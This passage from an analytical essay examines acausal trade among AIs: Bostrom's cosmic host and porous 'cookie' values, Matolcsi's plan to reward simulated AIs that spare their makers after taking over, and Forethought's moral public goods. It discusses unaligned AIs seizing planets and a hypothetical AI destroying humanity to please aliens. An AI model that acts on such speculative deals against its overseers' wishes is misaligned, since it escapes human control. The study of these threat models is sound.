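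Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) reaches similar conclusions while assuming less about what the norms contain. The cosmic host is whatever entity or group has the most influence over the cosmos. It might consist of galactic civilisations, superintelligences, the creators of a simulation we live in, or a god. Bostrom thinks it probably exists, mainly because the universe may be infinite and because we may be living in a simulation.

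Bostrom lists several ways in which the host's members, if there are many, might have norms in common. Sufficiently enlightened individuals might converge on the same preferences. Societies might also come to share values once they have AI advisers and can redesign themselves. This hasn't happened on Earth, but he argues that this is not strong evidence against it, because nobody has had these technologies yet. Failed attempts to align AIs might nearly all produce AIs with the same unintended goal. Finally, members with different preferences might coordinate by predicting one another's choices. Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these possibilities is.

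Bostrom also explains why a reasoner could not infer the norms from a survey of the host's preferences, even if it had one. The norms might give more weight to members with more power or resources, or they might reflect ideals that few members live up to. Votes might go to individuals, to civilisations or even to units of energy. He thinks we should not simply pick the scheme that seems fairest to us. AIs would face the same choice when setting the weights in jsalvatier's combined utility function.

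Bostrom's inferences are mostly about the attitude a new superintelligence should take. He thinks it should be modest, law-abiding and cooperative, and should respect the host's preferences as far as it can determine them. He admits that without direct communication, our own moral thinking may be our only source of information about the host's moral views, although it could help to imagine how observers with a different evolutionary history would see things. He would also keep options open until humanity, or a superintelligence it builds, understands the norms better.

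Bostrom suggests that the host may care less about which goals a new AI has than about how cooperative it is. Its cooperativeness could depend on its decision theory and on how easily its desires can be satisfied. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred galaxies. An AI with similar preferences has less reason to fight over the rest of the universe. If this is right, an AI could cooperate with its neighbours without knowing their ultimate goals.

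### What shared norms leave open

Most of the norms that Critch and Bostrom derive are rules about how agents should treat one another, and they are compatible with a huge variety of final goals. In Oesterheld's example, the queen who wants only paperclips and the king who wants only staples could both refuse to steal, keep their promises and respect every boundary. Someone who knew only this about them couldn't infer what either of them wanted.

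Critch recommends such norms partly because almost any agent benefits if others find it predictable and trustworthy. To that extent, the norms are like survival and resources, which are useful to agents with many different goals. If a distant AI is honest only because honesty gets it more paperclips, it does not benefit when an AI in another galaxy is honest.

But some agents may value the norms for their own sake. People often object to cruelty in places they will never visit, and evolved creatures elsewhere might too. If many distant agents want nobody anywhere to be killed or exploited, an AI can benefit them by not killing or exploiting anyone in its own region, even if it knows nothing else about their goals.

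The value of the favour depends on how many agents have such concerns. Critch's argument from adaptiveness gives little reason to expect many to have them, because caring about places it can't affect doesn't help a civilisation survive or grow. When a commenter asked about stealing from civilisations we have no causal connection to, Critch answered that the distinction between causal and acausal effects will eventually stop mattering to morality. He did not explain how natural selection would favour civilisations that ignore this distinction.

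Refraining from harm is also only a small part of what an AI could offer. An AI that takes over a lifeless galaxy doesn't steal from or kill anyone, but it still has to decide what to build there.

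## How much probability a cluster needs

An AI can be certain of its own goal and still work mostly for others. The 2012 objector doubted that an AI would act for the sake of aliens, because the probability of any one alien goal would be tiny beside the AI's evidence about its own makers' goals. But that evidence bears on what the AI should want, not on how much of its work should serve others. A baker knows her own tastes far better than her customers', yet she bakes most of her bread for them because they pay for it. In the earlier example of a million equally powerful AIs, each could likewise be sure of its own goal and still give it only a millionth of the weight.

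Ignorance about aliens also weakens the case for trade, as the objector argued. An AI that knows its own goal precisely can serve it without waste, while a favour based on a guess may be worth little to the recipient. How much this weakens the case depends on how the loss from a rough guess compares with the gain from trade.

### A small chance of a large number

jsalvatier replied that a cluster should be judged by its expected number of members rather than its probability. A cluster might have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing anywhere, but a million AIs might belong to it if it does. jsalvatier considered this equivalent to being certain that 1,000 such AIs exist. The objector complained that these numbers were arbitrary, and that one could equally imagine a cluster with a 90 per cent chance of existing and any number of members. That is a fair criticism of the numbers, but it doesn't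 settle whether multiplying them is the right method.

The product matters only relative to the total. A thousand expected AIs would dominate a population of 1,500 but hardly matter in a population of a billion. jsalvatier pointed out that a big universe makes large expected numbers easy to get, but it does so for every other cluster too. The relevant measure is the cluster's share of all the resources that AIs can be expected to own. Counting resources is also safer than counting AIs, because an AI could otherwise gain influence by copying itself. Bostrom (2014) warned of this incentive in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* and proposed counting only superintelligences that arose independently.

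The equality also holds only for a risk-neutral AI, which values a million favours a thousand times as much as a thousand favours. For an AI whose satisfaction grows with the square root of what it receives, a certain 1,000 favours are worth about 32 units. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a million favours is worth 1 unit, since the square root of a million is 1,000. To reduce this risk, the AI would have to spread its favours over several unrelated clusters. Dealing with many members of the same cluster doesn't help, because either all of them exist or none do.

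### The weights in a compromise

An ideal bargain would turn these shares into weights in a compromise utility function, the weighted sum that all the participants would maximise. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog post *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (MSR is the earlier name for ECL), a perfect reasoner would choose the weights so that everyone can expect to gain equally, perhaps in proportion to their power.

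The weights mean nothing until the utility functions are on a common scale, because *u* and 100*u* represent the same goal. One remedy is variance normalisation, which divides each function by the amount usually at stake for it. Suppose an agent's choices typically make a difference of 10 units to goal P but only 0.1 to goal Q. Without rescaling, the agent would nearly always ignore Q. After rescaling, a rare opportunity to gain 5 units for Q counts as fifty times Q's usual stakes, and the agent should probably take it. CLR favours a correction of this kind because agents looking for the easiest ways to create value would otherwise neglect everyone who is hard to benefit.

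Even with the right weights, an AI might give a small cluster nothing. If steel is equally useful for two goals and one has a slightly higher weight, the AI maximises the weighted sum by using all its steel for that one. The other goal is served only by AIs in places better suited to it, or once the first goal needs no more steel. Agents could instead choose a goal at random, with odds that match the weights. CLR suggests this for people who can't tell which of several value systems they are best placed to help.

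According to CLR, including more value systems isn't always better. Each additional participant takes up some of everyone's attention, so the gains come from shared priorities and from agents doing what they are best at, not from the number of participants. CLR therefore advises people to help value systems they already know from Earth, after adjusting for how common each would be without accidents of history. Civilisations with completely alien values would presumably do the same for the values they know. This avoids the need for a prior over alien goals, but people on Earth would benefit only if some distant civilisations know values like theirs.

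### Three clusters and a trillion other goals

In a hypothetical case, an AI has concluded that 3 per cent of all expected resources belong to AIs with goal A, 2 per cent to AIs with goal B and 1 per cent to AIs with goal C. It can describe all three goals. The other 94 per cent is spread evenly over a trillion other goals, so each has about a trillionth of the total. Even goal C has about ten billion times as much as any one of them.

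If the AI owned 100 billion galaxies and divided them in proportion, A would get 3 billion, B 2 billion and C 1 billion. Each of the trillion scattered goals would get about a tenth of a galaxy, which is plenty, since it still contains billions of stars. The AI knows what A, B and C are, but to give the scattered goals their shares, it would have to find them among a far larger number of goals that nobody has.

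An AI with one of the scattered goals can do a favour for AIs that want A, but no other AI can guess what it would like in return. Indirect exchange doesn't help, because no AI in the chain knows what favour to do for it. Unless it can be compensated in some other way, it has no reason to take part. AIs that want A, B or C can guess one another's goals, so they can trade among themselves. However, they hold only 6 per cent of all resources, and those that want A hold half of that.

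In this case a cluster only has to be large compared with the other goals that reasoners can identify, so the 94 per cent doesn't reduce the clusters' shares. All three clusters could be a thousand times smaller and still have the same shares of their market. But their members would all have to reach the same list of identifiable goals, and a risk-averse AI would want to be fairly sure that the others exist.

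The scattered goals would have little collective influence on a given outcome if each favoured or opposed it independently and about equally often. Most of their influence would cancel out, just as heads and tails nearly balance in a trillion coin flips. The typical imbalance is the square root of a trillion, or a million. Together, the trillion goals would therefore have about a million times the influence of one of them, which is only about a ten-thousandth of the influence of C.

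The goals no longer cancel out if they lean even slightly in the same direction. If, on average, they favour some outcome 2 per cent as strongly as B's members want B, their combined pull is 0.94 × 2, or about 1.9 per cent, which is nearly as much as B has. A reasoner that knows nothing specific about most goals could therefore learn a lot by finding one thing that they tend to favour.

Agents with exactly opposite goals have nothing to offer each other, because each loses whatever the other gains. One participant in the 2012 discussion imagined a worse case, in which an alien race is so hostile to humanity that our AI destroys us to please the aliens, while their AI destroys them to please us. But if both peoples care more about surviving than about destroying the other, this exchange leaves both worse off, and a compromise that aims to benefit everyone would exclude it.

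Among goals that an AI can describe, the accuracy of the description matters as well as the goal's weight. Suppose the AI understands B well enough that its favours achieve 90 per cent of what B's own members could achieve with the same resources. It understands A only roughly, and because values may be fragile, its favours to A achieve only 10 per cent. Resources spent on B then count for 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, and the same resources spent on A count for 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. B therefore has six times as much influence on the AI's decision, although A has the higher weight.

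### The cost of singling out a goal

A more mathematical version of the objector's worry came up in a dispute about whether distant civilisations could get an AI to spare humanity by offering it a reward. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (David Matolcsi, 2024) proposes that a civilisation that has kept control of its AI should later simulate many societies on the verge of building one. If an AI takes over in a simulation and leaves its makers alone, the civilisation gives it ten planets in the real universe. An AI that takes over a real planet can't tell that it isn't in a simulation, so it has a reason to give up one planet for the chance of ten. Matolcsi considers this basically the same as acausal trade.

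The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, whose earlier arguments Matolcsi was answering, objected that the survivors wouldn't know which AI to trade with. One AI might make paperclips, another giant gold obelisks, and there are a huge number of other possibilities. In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares argued that the amount distant civilisations can offer for humanity in particular falls exponentially with the number of bits of information they lack. Each missing bit, like a yes-or-no question they can't answer, halves the share of their budget that reaches the right AI. With 37 missing bits, a budget of 100 billion galaxies would deliver less than one galaxy.

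Bits are another way of writing probabilities. Singling out a goal with a probability of 3 per cent takes about 5 bits, and singling out one with a probability of one in a trillion takes about 40. The exponential fall therefore means that each goal receives an amount proportional to its probability, and it affects A, B and C very little.

Spreading probability over many possible goals is a serious obstacle to benefiting one particular stranger, but less of an obstacle for an AI that is content to benefit any stranger who might cooperate. If the AI knew which trillion goals strangers had and chose among them at random, every favour would suit someone. A trillion is about 2⁴⁰, so if the AI's list instead had 2⁶⁰ equally plausible goals, about one favour in a million would suit anyone. The loss depends only on the 20 bits by which the list is too long.

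Soares gave a reason to expect many extra bits. A reasoner could easily invent plausible AIs and still almost never describe one that the history of the universe would produce. The problem is similar for a gas that was once squeezed into a corner of a box and has since spread out. It is easy to describe a plausible arrangement of its molecules, but almost none of these arrangements would return to the corner if time ran backwards.

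Matolcsi replied that the simulators don't need to guess the real AI's goal. He imagined that a paperclip maximiser in the real world and a corkscrew maximiser in a simulation both learn that one of them is simulated, but not which. Each should give up one planet for an even chance of getting ten. The simulators reward only the corkscrew maximiser, whose goal they can observe, and the paperclip maximiser cooperates even though no simulator thought of paperclips.

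Soares thought the even odds were the mistake. The simulators could choose among exponentially many plausible AIs, so unless they ran exponentially many simulations, any particular AI should be almost certain that it is real. Matolcsi answered that the AI is just as ignorant as the simulators about which AIs nature produces, and that the odd details of its world, such as the strength of gravity or the number of eyes its makers have, are equally surprising whether it is real or simulated. If half of all civilisations keep control of their AIs, and each of these simulates two takeovers, then two-thirds of the AIs that take over are simulated. Another commenter sided with Soares, arguing that Solomonoff's prior penalises the simulation hypothesis because a program has to specify a universe and then find a simulation inside it. Matolcsi thought finding the right planet takes about as much information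 in either case. He and Soares each offered to bet 100 dollars on the verdict of independent judges.

Matolcsi's count seems right as long as the AI can't distinguish simulated AIs from real ones. He concedes that the plan is in trouble if an AI knows much better than the simulators what real universes contain. Even if he is right, the AI still has to guess what the simulators want. He says the plan could fail because there may be too many potential simulators with different goals, but he considers this unlikely. The most obvious simulators are the descendants of people like the AI's makers, and the AI can read what its makers wrote, including his post. It would have no such evidence about a civilisation unlike the one that built it.

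### Cookies that strangers can guess

Bostrom's 2014 paper describes how distant AIs could reward an AI without knowing its main goal. The AI's designers could give it a second, "porous" value, a desire for something spread over a huge region that it can't provide alone but that other AIs can each provide using few resources. For example, it might want every Hubble volume, a region roughly the size of the observable universe, to contain at least one "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte data file. Distant AIs would make cookies in return for some influence over what this AI does.

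Bostrom intended this as a fallback for humanity. If people tried to build an AI with human values and got a paperclip maximiser instead, the wish for cookies would still give it a reason to please other AIs, and some of those might want it to treat humans well.

For this to work, the recipe for a cookie must be easy to program, hard for a human-level civilisation to discover, and easy for a superintelligence to guess. Cookies must also take few resources to make, and AIs must be unlikely to make them by accident. A superintelligence can try many recipes, so it doesn't need to identify the right one exactly. Bostrom estimates that it could easily make a septillion (10²⁴) different cookies if each took no more resources than a floppy disk. That many guesses can make up for about 80 missing bits, but a one-megabyte file has 8 million bits, so guessing at random would be hopeless. The recipe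 has to be a focal point that narrows the possibilities to a manageable number.

Bostrom also considered using the human genome as the recipe, so that only AIs from civilisations like ours would know it. In a small universe, probably no one else has our DNA. In a universe large enough for someone else to have it, countless other species would have built AIs that want cookies based on their own DNA. A superintelligence could then make a cookie from almost any genome and expect some AI to want it, so the recipe would no longer pick out partners like us.

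The porous value need not replace the AI's main goal. Bostrom combines them in the formula

*U* = *U*₁(1 + *γU*₂) + *εU*₂,

which applies when *U*₁ is not negative. Here *U*₁ is the main goal, *U*₂ is the fraction of independently arising alien AIs that make a cookie, *γ* sets the importance of cookies, and *ε* is a tiny number that keeps the AI interested in cookies even if *U*₁ is zero.

If a paperclip maximiser has 100 billion galaxies and a *γ* of 0.1, a rise from 0 to 1 per cent in the share of alien AIs that make cookies raises the factor in brackets from 1 to 1.001. The AI would therefore give up about a thousandth of its galaxies, or 10⁸, for this increase. Bostrom gives 10⁹, which would be correct for a rise of ten percentage points.

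Bostrom then assumes that alien AIs capture only 1 per cent of the gains from this trade, that 1 per cent of them have any human-friendly values, and that these values carry 1 per cent of the decision power within that group. Humans would get a millionth of the 10⁸ galaxies, which is 100, not the thousand he reports. His argument still holds, because 100 galaxies would satisfy most human wishes.

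A prior over goals would have to supply numbers like the 1 per cent of alien AIs with human-friendly values. If that share were one in a trillion, humans would get a hundred-millionth of a galaxy, or about 1,000 stars if a galaxy has 100 billion. A very small cluster can therefore be enough if its members want something modest. But Bostrom assumes that the other alien AIs are indifferent to humans on balance. If the share of friendly AIs were that small, a slight excess of hostile ones could outweigh it.

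It would also be a problem if too many AIs made cookies, because the influence each gets would fall until it was worth no more than the resources needed to make a cookie. The LessWrong post *Universes can specialize* similarly argues that if someone badly wants a particular QR code in your universe, you can't get much in return for making it, because others in your universe would compete to do so. Bostrom suggests that the AI count only cookies made by a limited number of the nearest AIs. Conversely, if many AIs want the same cookies, each may hope that another will reward the makers. He suggests that an AI count only cookies made specifically to trade with it.

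Cookies would allow an AI with one of the trillion scattered goals to trade with A, B and C, because their members could give it cookies without knowing what else it wants. But the AI would still have to know how its partners want it to use the influence they traded for, so partners with obscure goals would get little for their cookies.

### Goods that many goals value

A favour can also suit many strangers at once. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, gives an example with a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Everyone cares a thousand times as much about their own simulations as about the shared good, so without an agreement they all make simulations. If they all agree to make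 the shared good instead, each gets a million times as much of it as they could have made alone, and so ends up a thousand times better off.

Trades between two agents with different goals usually produce much smaller gains. If each agent owns a galaxy and has utility linear in resources, even a product almost perfect for both would only about double what each gets. A hundredfold gain would require a product nearly ideal for a hundred value systems at once.

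On Earth, people would be tempted to let others provide the shared good. Forethought argues that ECL removes this temptation, because an agent that keeps its resources gets evidence that similar agents elsewhere do the same. The agent's gain from contributing depends on the number of correlated agents who value the shared good divided by the number who share the agent's private goal. Forethought thinks this ratio could exceed 10³⁰, though its authors disagree about how large it is.

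This changes the conclusion about the trillion scattered goals. Assume that equally many AIs have each goal, and that their decisions are equally correlated. If they all value some common good a thousandth as much as their own goal, they become a billion times better off by switching to it. If only one goal in a million includes this concern for the common good, the AIs with those goals still become a thousand times better off by switching. They break even when a thousand goals include it, which is one in a billion.

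The AIs still have to identify the good and value it at least a little. Most people would value flourishing civilisations in another galaxy to some degree, but an AI that cares only about paperclips would not, and adding more AIs like it makes no difference. Forethought suggests that civilisations capable of ECL might share preferences for things like survival, growth and knowledge. As with honesty, though, a distant AI would benefit only if it valued these things for their own sake, wherever they occurred.

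An AI might do better by trading within a small cluster that cares intensely about something than by promoting the most widely shared good. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values benefits to the nation a hundred times as much as the good that everyone values, and so would rather coordinate with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide. The calculations also assume that value grows in proportion to resources. Many people seem to spend a fixed fraction of their money on charity however much good it does, and agents like that would not give more if their contributions became more effective.

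### Large gains from a rough guess

If the gains from trade are large enough, trade is worthwhile even with a poor guess about the other AI's goals. In the earlier example of time and space, each AI expected 5.5 units without trade and 10 with it, of which 5 came from the other AI. If the favours achieve only a fraction *q* of their intended value, each AI expects 5 + 5*q* units, which is more than 5.5 whenever *q* is above 10 per cent. *Universes can specialize* argues that differences between universes are the most important source of gains from acausal trade. Some universes may be much better than ours for producing what we want, while ours is better for producing something else.

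The post adds that AIs may also gain by disagreeing about how much weight to give different universes. For instance, two AIs may each control half of the resources in two kinds of universe, R and S. The first AI gives R 90 per cent of the weight and S 10 per cent, and the second does the reverse. Without a trade, each gets half of what it could want, by its own weights. If they devote everything in R to the first AI's goal and everything in S to the second's, each gets 90 per cent, provided favours achieve their full intended value. Both still gain as long as favours achieve more than a ninth of that value, since 0.9 × (½ + ½ × ⅑) = ½. To make this trade, each AI must guess the other's weights as well as its goal. If all AIs derived the same weights, they could not gain in this way.
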